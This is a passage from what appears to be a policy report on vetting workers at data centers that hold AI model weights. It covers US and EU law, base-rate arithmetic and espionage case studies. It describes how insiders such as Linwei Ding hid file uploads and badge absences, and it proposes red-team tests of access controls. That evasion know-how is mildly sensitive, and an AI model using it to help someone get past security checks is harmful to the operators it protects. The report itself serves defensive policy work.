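Under the ADA, a test for illegal drugs is not a medical examination, but an alcohol test is. An operator can therefore test applicants for cocaine before making an offer but should wait until after the offer to test for alcohol. California courts have generally accepted drug tests for applicants. They are more skeptical of random tests for existing employees unless an employee's mistake could hurt someone, so random tests would be easier to justify for an armed guard than for a firmware administrator.

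Since 2024, California has barred most employers from penalizing people for using cannabis off duty and away from work. These employers also cannot rely on a test that detects only inactive traces of cannabis, which can stay in the body for weeks. They may still forbid people to work while impaired and may use tests that detect active THC.

The law does not protect workers in the building and construction trades, so the operator could apply a stricter rule to an electrician hired for a refit than to its own technicians. It also exempts jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance, and it does not override federal laws that require drug tests. A license condition that copied the nuclear tests would therefore make off-duty cannabis use grounds for exclusion again. AI regulators should probably leave cannabis out of any required tests to avoid this.

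### Fingerprints, faces and computer monitoring

A data center in Illinois needs a written release before it scans anyone's fingerprint or face. Under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a careless violation can cost $1,000 per person and a reckless one $5,000, and workers don't have to prove harm. If the example site scanned all 600 refit workers at the door without releases, it could owe $600,000 even if the violations were only careless. The act has no general exception for security sites. A federal rule requiring fingerprint locks would probably not remove the duty to get releases, because an operator could easily comply with both.

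California makes it a crime to require fingerprints as a condition of employment in order to pass them to another employer or third party, if the prints could be used against the worker. This could complicate a shared database that lets a second data center check an engineer's fingerprints against those taken at the first. A federal law that set up the database should explicitly authorize the transfer.

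Federal law generally lets employers monitor their own computers, especially if employees have agreed to it. New York requires written notice at hiring. An operator should give that notice everywhere, since doing so takes little effort and may deter some thieves. Even with notice, the operator may not use monitoring to spy on union organizing.

Monitoring people outside work systems is much harder. California forbids employers to demand passwords to personal social media accounts and requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. An operator could record a custodian's commands on a server that holds weights, but could not secretly record the custodian's conversation in a break room unless a license condition explicitly authorized it. There is little reason to authorize this, because the server logs are much better evidence of theft.

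### A technician with an old conviction and heavy debt

Suppose the example site is in California and wants to hire a hardware technician for $85,000 a year. The technician would have unescorted access to the machine halls and carry away drives that may hold readable checkpoints. Nine years ago, the technician stole laptops from an employer and pleaded guilty to felony theft. The technician left jail eight years ago with no parole to serve and now owes $60,000, including $15,000 in medical debt.

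If the operator acts alone, it makes a conditional offer and orders a report. Federal law allows agencies to report old convictions, as iprospectcheck's *California Background Checks* points out, but the California act does not. The report leaves out the theft because the technician was released more than seven years ago.

The operator could send its own investigators to the courthouse, since the seven-year limit applies only to reporting agencies. But California automatically seals many older convictions after people have stayed out of trouble, and employers are not allowed to consider sealed convictions, so the operator will probably never learn about the theft. It can order a credit report because the drives may contain trade secrets. The report would show $45,000 of debt but not the medical bills. Many honest people owe that much, so the operator would probably hire the technician.

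Under a license condition modeled on nuclear rules, the regulator would send the technician's fingerprints to the FBI. The conviction would probably appear, because sealing a state record does not always remove it from FBI files. A reviewing official would then know that the heavily indebted technician had once stolen computer equipment from an employer.

| | Operator acting alone | License condition modeled on nuclear rules |
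|---|---|---|
| Asking about convictions | Only after a conditional offer | Can ask earlier |
| Theft conviction | Probably hidden | Probably visible in FBI records |
| Credit report | Allowed if the job gives access to trade secrets | Required |
| Off-duty cannabis | Cannot count | Can count if the condition requires the test |
| Psychological test | Possible after an offer, but legally risky | Required |
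| Copy of a commercial report | On request, within three business days | Same |
| Chance to respond | At least five business days if the operator relies on a conviction | At least ten days to challenge the FBI record, and an internal review |

The official would not have to reject the technician. Eight years without another offense is good evidence of change, and a repayment plan would help. The operator could also encrypt the drives or have the technician work with a partner until the debts fell. On its own, the operator would not have known to consider these precautions.

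California lets a background-check agency report older convictions only if a government regulator "explicitly" requires the employer to check for them, so the regulator's condition should require a check for convictions of any age and say whether that includes sealed ones. If the regulator merely approved a security plan in which the operator chose those checks, the exception might not apply.

### Europe

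European law is stricter about criminal records but leaves many details to each country, so an operator in Germany and one in Ireland could face different rules for the same job. Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organization to process data on convictions only under official control or when EU or national law authorizes it, even if the applicant consents.

A US-style search of court records may also fail in the EU. In *Endemol Shine Finland* (2024), a company asked a Finnish court to tell it orally about a person's criminal cases. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that answering orally still counted as processing personal data, and that a court could not give such information to just anyone who asked.

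Article 8 of the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive excludes digital infrastructure, including commercial data-center providers, from the part of the directive that covers background checks. For other critical infrastructure, Article 14 requires member states to set conditions under which operators can request checks on people in sensitive jobs, including those with remote access. The checks must confirm identity and cover criminal records relevant to the job, and they can draw on records from other EU countries. A member state may extend similar rules to data centers under its own law.

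Commercial data centers fall under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. A 2024 regulation under it requires them to verify, as far as feasible, the backgrounds of employees whose roles make it necessary. The regulation does not give them access to criminal records, so they still need a national law that satisfies the GDPR to check those. A lab that runs a data center only for itself may not have the duty to check, because NIS2's definition of data-center services excludes in-house facilities.

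## Whether vetting stops insiders

A vetting program can comply with every employment law and still miss a malicious insider. It is hard to know how often this happens, because thefts that vetting prevents leave no trace and successful ones may go undetected.

### What a program can and cannot count

An operator can count denials, positive drug tests, alerts and known betrayals, but none of these numbers means much alone. An operator that rejects ten applicants may have kept out a thief or turned away ten honest people with debts, and it will never learn which because none of them got the chance to steal. A rise in alerts might reflect worse conduct or just a lower alarm threshold. About 1 percent of drug tests at nuclear plants come back positive, but that figure measures drug use, not sabotage. The discovery of 73 airport workers with terrorism-related codes revealed a gap in TSA's records,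 but nobody showed that any of the workers was dangerous.

The number of known betrayals is the measure closest to what a regulator cares about, but it leaves out thieves who were never caught and people whom the program deterred. Some applicants withdraw when they see the questionnaire. A few of them may be spies, but most probably don't want an employer to see their debts.

A low count of discovered thefts is weak evidence that vetting works, because such thefts would be rare even without it. Suppose a site with no vetting has a 1 percent chance each year of a theft that somebody discovers. Its chance of going ten years without one is 90 percent. If vetting halved the yearly risk, that chance would rise to 95 percent, and a regulator could not tell from the records which site vetted its staff. Records from fifty sites over five years would be better but still weak evidence. The chance of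 no discovered thefts at any of the sites would be 8 percent without vetting and 29 percent with it.

The count also depends on what governments and companies reveal. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) reports that public espionage cases tripled in the 1980s, partly because the government had changed its policy on prosecuting spies. Officials sometimes avoid a trial because it would expose secrets. An AI company that lost its weights might keep quiet for other reasons, such as protecting its share price.

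Nowrasteh (2021) argues in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, which covers 1990 to 2019, that the benefits of measures against espionage should exceed their costs. This test is sensible, but a regulator can estimate the costs of vetting far more easily than its benefits.

### Americans who became spies

The Defense Department has studied American spies for decades, through a research center it set up after a series of arrests in 1985. Herbig (2017) analyzed 209 people in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, using mostly press reports, court papers and other open sources. The sample includes leakers, unregistered foreign agents, and people who stole trade secrets or broke export laws, as well as traditional spies. A few defected or died before a court could convict them.

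| When they began | People | Held a clearance | No clearance | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 12 | 5 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 21 | 3 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 29 | 1 |
| Total | 209 | 138 | 62 | 9 |

About two-thirds of the 209 held a clearance when they began. Of the 62 without one, 22 worked with an accomplice who had or remembered secrets, 10 used their own memories of earlier access, and two had kept documents from a job. In all, 172 cases, or 82 percent, depended on someone the government had at some point trusted with classified information.

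The two-thirds figure doesn't measure how often clearances fail, because spies need access to secrets and clearance holders have it. The sample also leaves out would-be spies whom investigators turned away and the millions of clearance holders who never betrayed anything.

It is hard to say exactly how many turned only after the government hired them, since that requires knowing when each person first considered spying. But Herbig and Wiskoff, who studied 150 spies in an earlier edition, concluded that very few people apply for access intending to spy. In the later edition, half of those who began spying after 1990 were at least 40, which is consistent with this conclusion. Herbig and Wiskoff recommended spending more on rechecking experienced staff, preferably at random times.

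Some of the exceptions did great damage. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student, and she recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. In 1985 the two trained secretly in Cuba, where they practiced taking polygraphs, according to Herbig. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and passed on secrets for about 17 years. A foreign intelligence service could do the same to an AI company by recruiting a computer-science student and waiting for the company to hire them.

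Warning signs are common among spies but do not identify them. Of the spies in the earlier edition, 80 percent had shown at least one problem covered by the government's adjudicative guidelines. For example, 44 percent had foreign attachments, 39 percent had debts that made them willing to sell information, and 27 percent used illegal drugs. Herbig and Wiskoff had no comparable figures for honest clearance holders, many of whom also have debts or relatives abroad. They also found at least six people who passed government screening while already spying.

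Better checks might have stopped some of these people. A 2008 edition included 11 spies who had begun since 2000, nine of them with clearances. Three of the nine had hidden parts of their past or used false identities or documents when they applied, according to The Washington Times (2008).

Vetting can also push someone toward betrayal. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defense contractor Northrop, fell into debt when his marriage failed. In 1984 he feared that his next reinvestigation would uncover the debts and that he would lose his job. He offered classified documents to the Soviets because of this, and the FBI caught him. If he could have reported the debts and kept his pay, he would have had less reason to offer the documents.

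### The arithmetic of rare offenders

The National Research Council's review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example in which 10 of 10,000 government employees are spies and all 10,000 take a polygraph. The example assumes a test more accurate than the research supports. If examiners set the test to catch 80 percent of the spies, 1,606 people fail, and 1,598 of them are honest. If examiners set it to spare almost all honest employees, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

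The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs detect lies about a specific event better than chance but are too inaccurate for screening employees, though they might still deter some people or draw out confessions. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, failed a routine polygraph 16 months after he began selling secrets to Russia, which helped the FBI catch him. But Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, passed one in 1994 while spying for Cuba.

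Most private employers may not use polygraphs, but the same arithmetic applies to background checks and to software that flags unusual behavior. Suppose one of the example site's 400 regular workers is a hostile insider. The operator uses a screen that catches 80 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people. On average it flags 0.8 insiders and about 20 honest workers, or about 21 people in all. The chance that a flagged person is the insider is about 4 percent:

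0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.05 × 399) ≈ 0.04

The screen is still useful, because without it each employee's chance of being the insider would be 0.25 percent. But an operator that fired everyone it flagged would dismiss about 20 honest people and still have a one-in-five chance of keeping the insider. It should treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, as the council would treat a failed polygraph.

| Approach | Chance of catching the insider | Honest people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is the insider |
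|---|---|---|---|
| Screen all 400 once | 80% | 20 | 4% |
| Screen all 400, then apply a second, equally accurate check to those flagged | 64% | 1 | 39% |
| Screen only the 20 who can reach weights, keys or firmware, if the insider is one of them | 80% | 1 | 46% |

The second row assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. Two searches of the same court records would not be independent, and a spy with a well-prepared false history might pass both checks. The third row is realistic only if hostile insiders concentrate in the most sensitive jobs. A foreign intelligence service would probably aim for those jobs, but a disgruntled technician could work in any job.

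One insider among 400 is also a pessimistic assumption. Herbig and Wiskoff counted 35 Americans known to have attempted or committed espionage in 1985, the peak year, when the Defense Department had 4.3 million clearance holders. Even if all 35 had held those clearances, that would be one spy in about 123,000 holders. At that rate, only one in about 7,700 people flagged by the same screen would be a spy. The true rate must be higher, because some spies are never caught, and it could be much higher at a company whose model weights several governments want.

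### What the checks missed

Edward Snowden was a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor with a Top Secret clearance when he gave journalists thousands of classified documents in 2013. A government review reportedly found that investigators had been careless when they rechecked him in 2011 and had not properly followed up a problem from his earlier job at the CIA. But even a careful investigator might have cleared him, because he seems to have acted out of political conviction and did not need money. His access was the larger problem, because as a systems administrator he could reach far more than his work required, and he collected files with ordinary web-crawling software. Tighter permissions and an alarm on bulk copying would have been more likely to stop him. The NSA later announced a two-person rule for its administrators.

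Officials had warnings about Jack Teixeira and did too little about them. Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group and received a 15-year sentence in 2024. His high school had suspended him over remarks about weapons. Investigators apparently knew this, but he still got a Top Secret clearance, and nobody told his unit about the concern. Supervisors later caught him looking at intelligence he did not need. They told him to stop, but some failed to report it fully to security officials, according to the Air Force's inspector general. An AI operator that relied on government clearances could also be left unaware of concerns that investigators knew about.

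The nuclear case is less clear. Sharif Mobley, an American, passed the industry's vetting and worked as a contract laborer at several plants between 2002 and 2008. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 on suspicion of links to al-Qaeda. No public evidence shows that he tried to harm a plant, and he may have become an extremist only after most of his checks. But coworkers reportedly remembered him talking about holy war. If nobody reported this at the time, behavioral observation failed. Such observation is probably weakest for workers who, like Mobley, move between sites and have few colleagues who know them well. The same would be true of a refit crew at a data center.

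In 2014 prosecutors charged a baggage handler at Atlanta's airport with carrying guns into the terminal for a former coworker, who had gone through the passenger checkpoint without them and then flew them to New York. The two moved more than 100 guns over several months. The handler could bring the guns in because his badge let him avoid the checkpoint, where he would have been searched. The background check required for the badge looked only for past crimes and known threats. Similarly, a technician could carry a drive out of a data center that searches visitors' bags but not its own technicians'.

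The insider case closest to the AI data center setting is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the hardware and software of the data centers where Google trains large AI models.

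In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026) because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, and each carries up to ten years in prison. The court had scheduled sentencing for September 1, but it is unclear what sentence Ding received. He was appealing by October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

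A check at hiring would probably have found nothing, because Ding began stealing three years later, while a Chinese startup was courting him. Later checks had more to find:

| Check | What it could have found | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Required reports of outside work | Talks about becoming the startup's chief technology officer | Ding kept his outside roles secret |
| Search of Chinese company records and investor events | The AI company that he founded in 2023 and ran while still at Google | It would have come after most of the thefts |
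| Monitoring of uploads | Confidential files going to a personal account from May 2022 | He disguised the files |
| Comparison of door and login records | A badge in use in California while Ding was in China | It needs reliable location data |
| Closer monitoring before departure | Downloads to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned | The files had already left Google's control |

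Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Ding disguised files by pasting material into a notes program and converting it to PDFs before uploading it, and that a coworker scanned his badge to make him seem present. Monitoring uploads would have been the best of these checks, since it could have exposed him in the first month. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Google did not discover it until late 2023, so a trained spy could presumably have done much better.

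### How a regulator could test a program

Since thefts are too rare to measure, a regulator should test whether the parts of a program work. It could start with a random sample of case files, both approvals and denials. Inspectors would contact some of the sources again and have a second official decide each case without knowing the original decision. If 60 randomly chosen files contained no serious errors, the regulator could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all files had one.

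Inspectors should watch guards, escorts and administrators at work, preferably without notice, as well as review files, because a company can lie about its procedures. In 1985 Randy Jeffries, a messenger without a clearance, took classified pages home from a Washington transcription company and tried to sell them to the Soviets. According to Herbig, the company had government approval to handle secrets but had lied to auditors about its procedures.

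The regulator could also plant test cases among job applicants, much as nuclear plants send disguised samples to drug laboratories. Volunteers would apply with a fake former employer, a borrowed identity or an undisclosed role at a foreign company. The regulator should also include volunteers with nothing to hide, because a screener could catch every planted problem by rejecting everyone. A licensing law would need to authorize the false statements and protect the volunteers' real records.

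These tests would give only rough estimates. If a screener caught 16 of 20 planted problems, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent. The regulator could narrow that range by combining results from several sites, but it would still be measuring performance only against tricks its own staff had thought of, and a foreign intelligence service may have better ones.

The same method works after hiring. An authorized tester could copy a harmless dummy file the size of a model, try to leave with a marked drive, or ask a coworker to lend a login. The regulator would record whether anyone stopped or reported the tester and how long that took. It could also submit a harmless command that looks like a routine repair but would create a hidden account, and see whether the second approver noticed, which Microsoft's digital escorts might well have failed to do.

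The regulator should also time how quickly the operator removes access. It could set up a test employee with a badge, a laptop, a remote session and an emergency account, then order a suspension without warning. The slowest result matters most, because a thief can use whatever access remains. If the badge stopped working in two minutes but the remote session stayed open for an hour, a real thief could have sent out a one-terabyte weight file four times at 10 gigabits per second.

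Finally, the regulator could send the same dozen anonymized cases to every site and compare the decisions. One might be the applicant with a nine-year-old drug conviction and a brother in a foreign ministry. If one site approved eleven of the cases and another approved five, at least one would be applying the rules badly. Agreement would not prove that the sites were right, since they could all share the same prejudice. To check, the regulator could send half the sites a version that changes only the applicant's birthplace, from Ohio to Iran.

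People who do not run or sell vetting should conduct these tests. The National Research Council similarly recommended that an organization with no stake in any particular technique manage much of the research on lie detection. The regulator could publish overall results, such as the share of planted problems that screeners caught, but should keep the details from anyone who might use them to prepare a better cover story.
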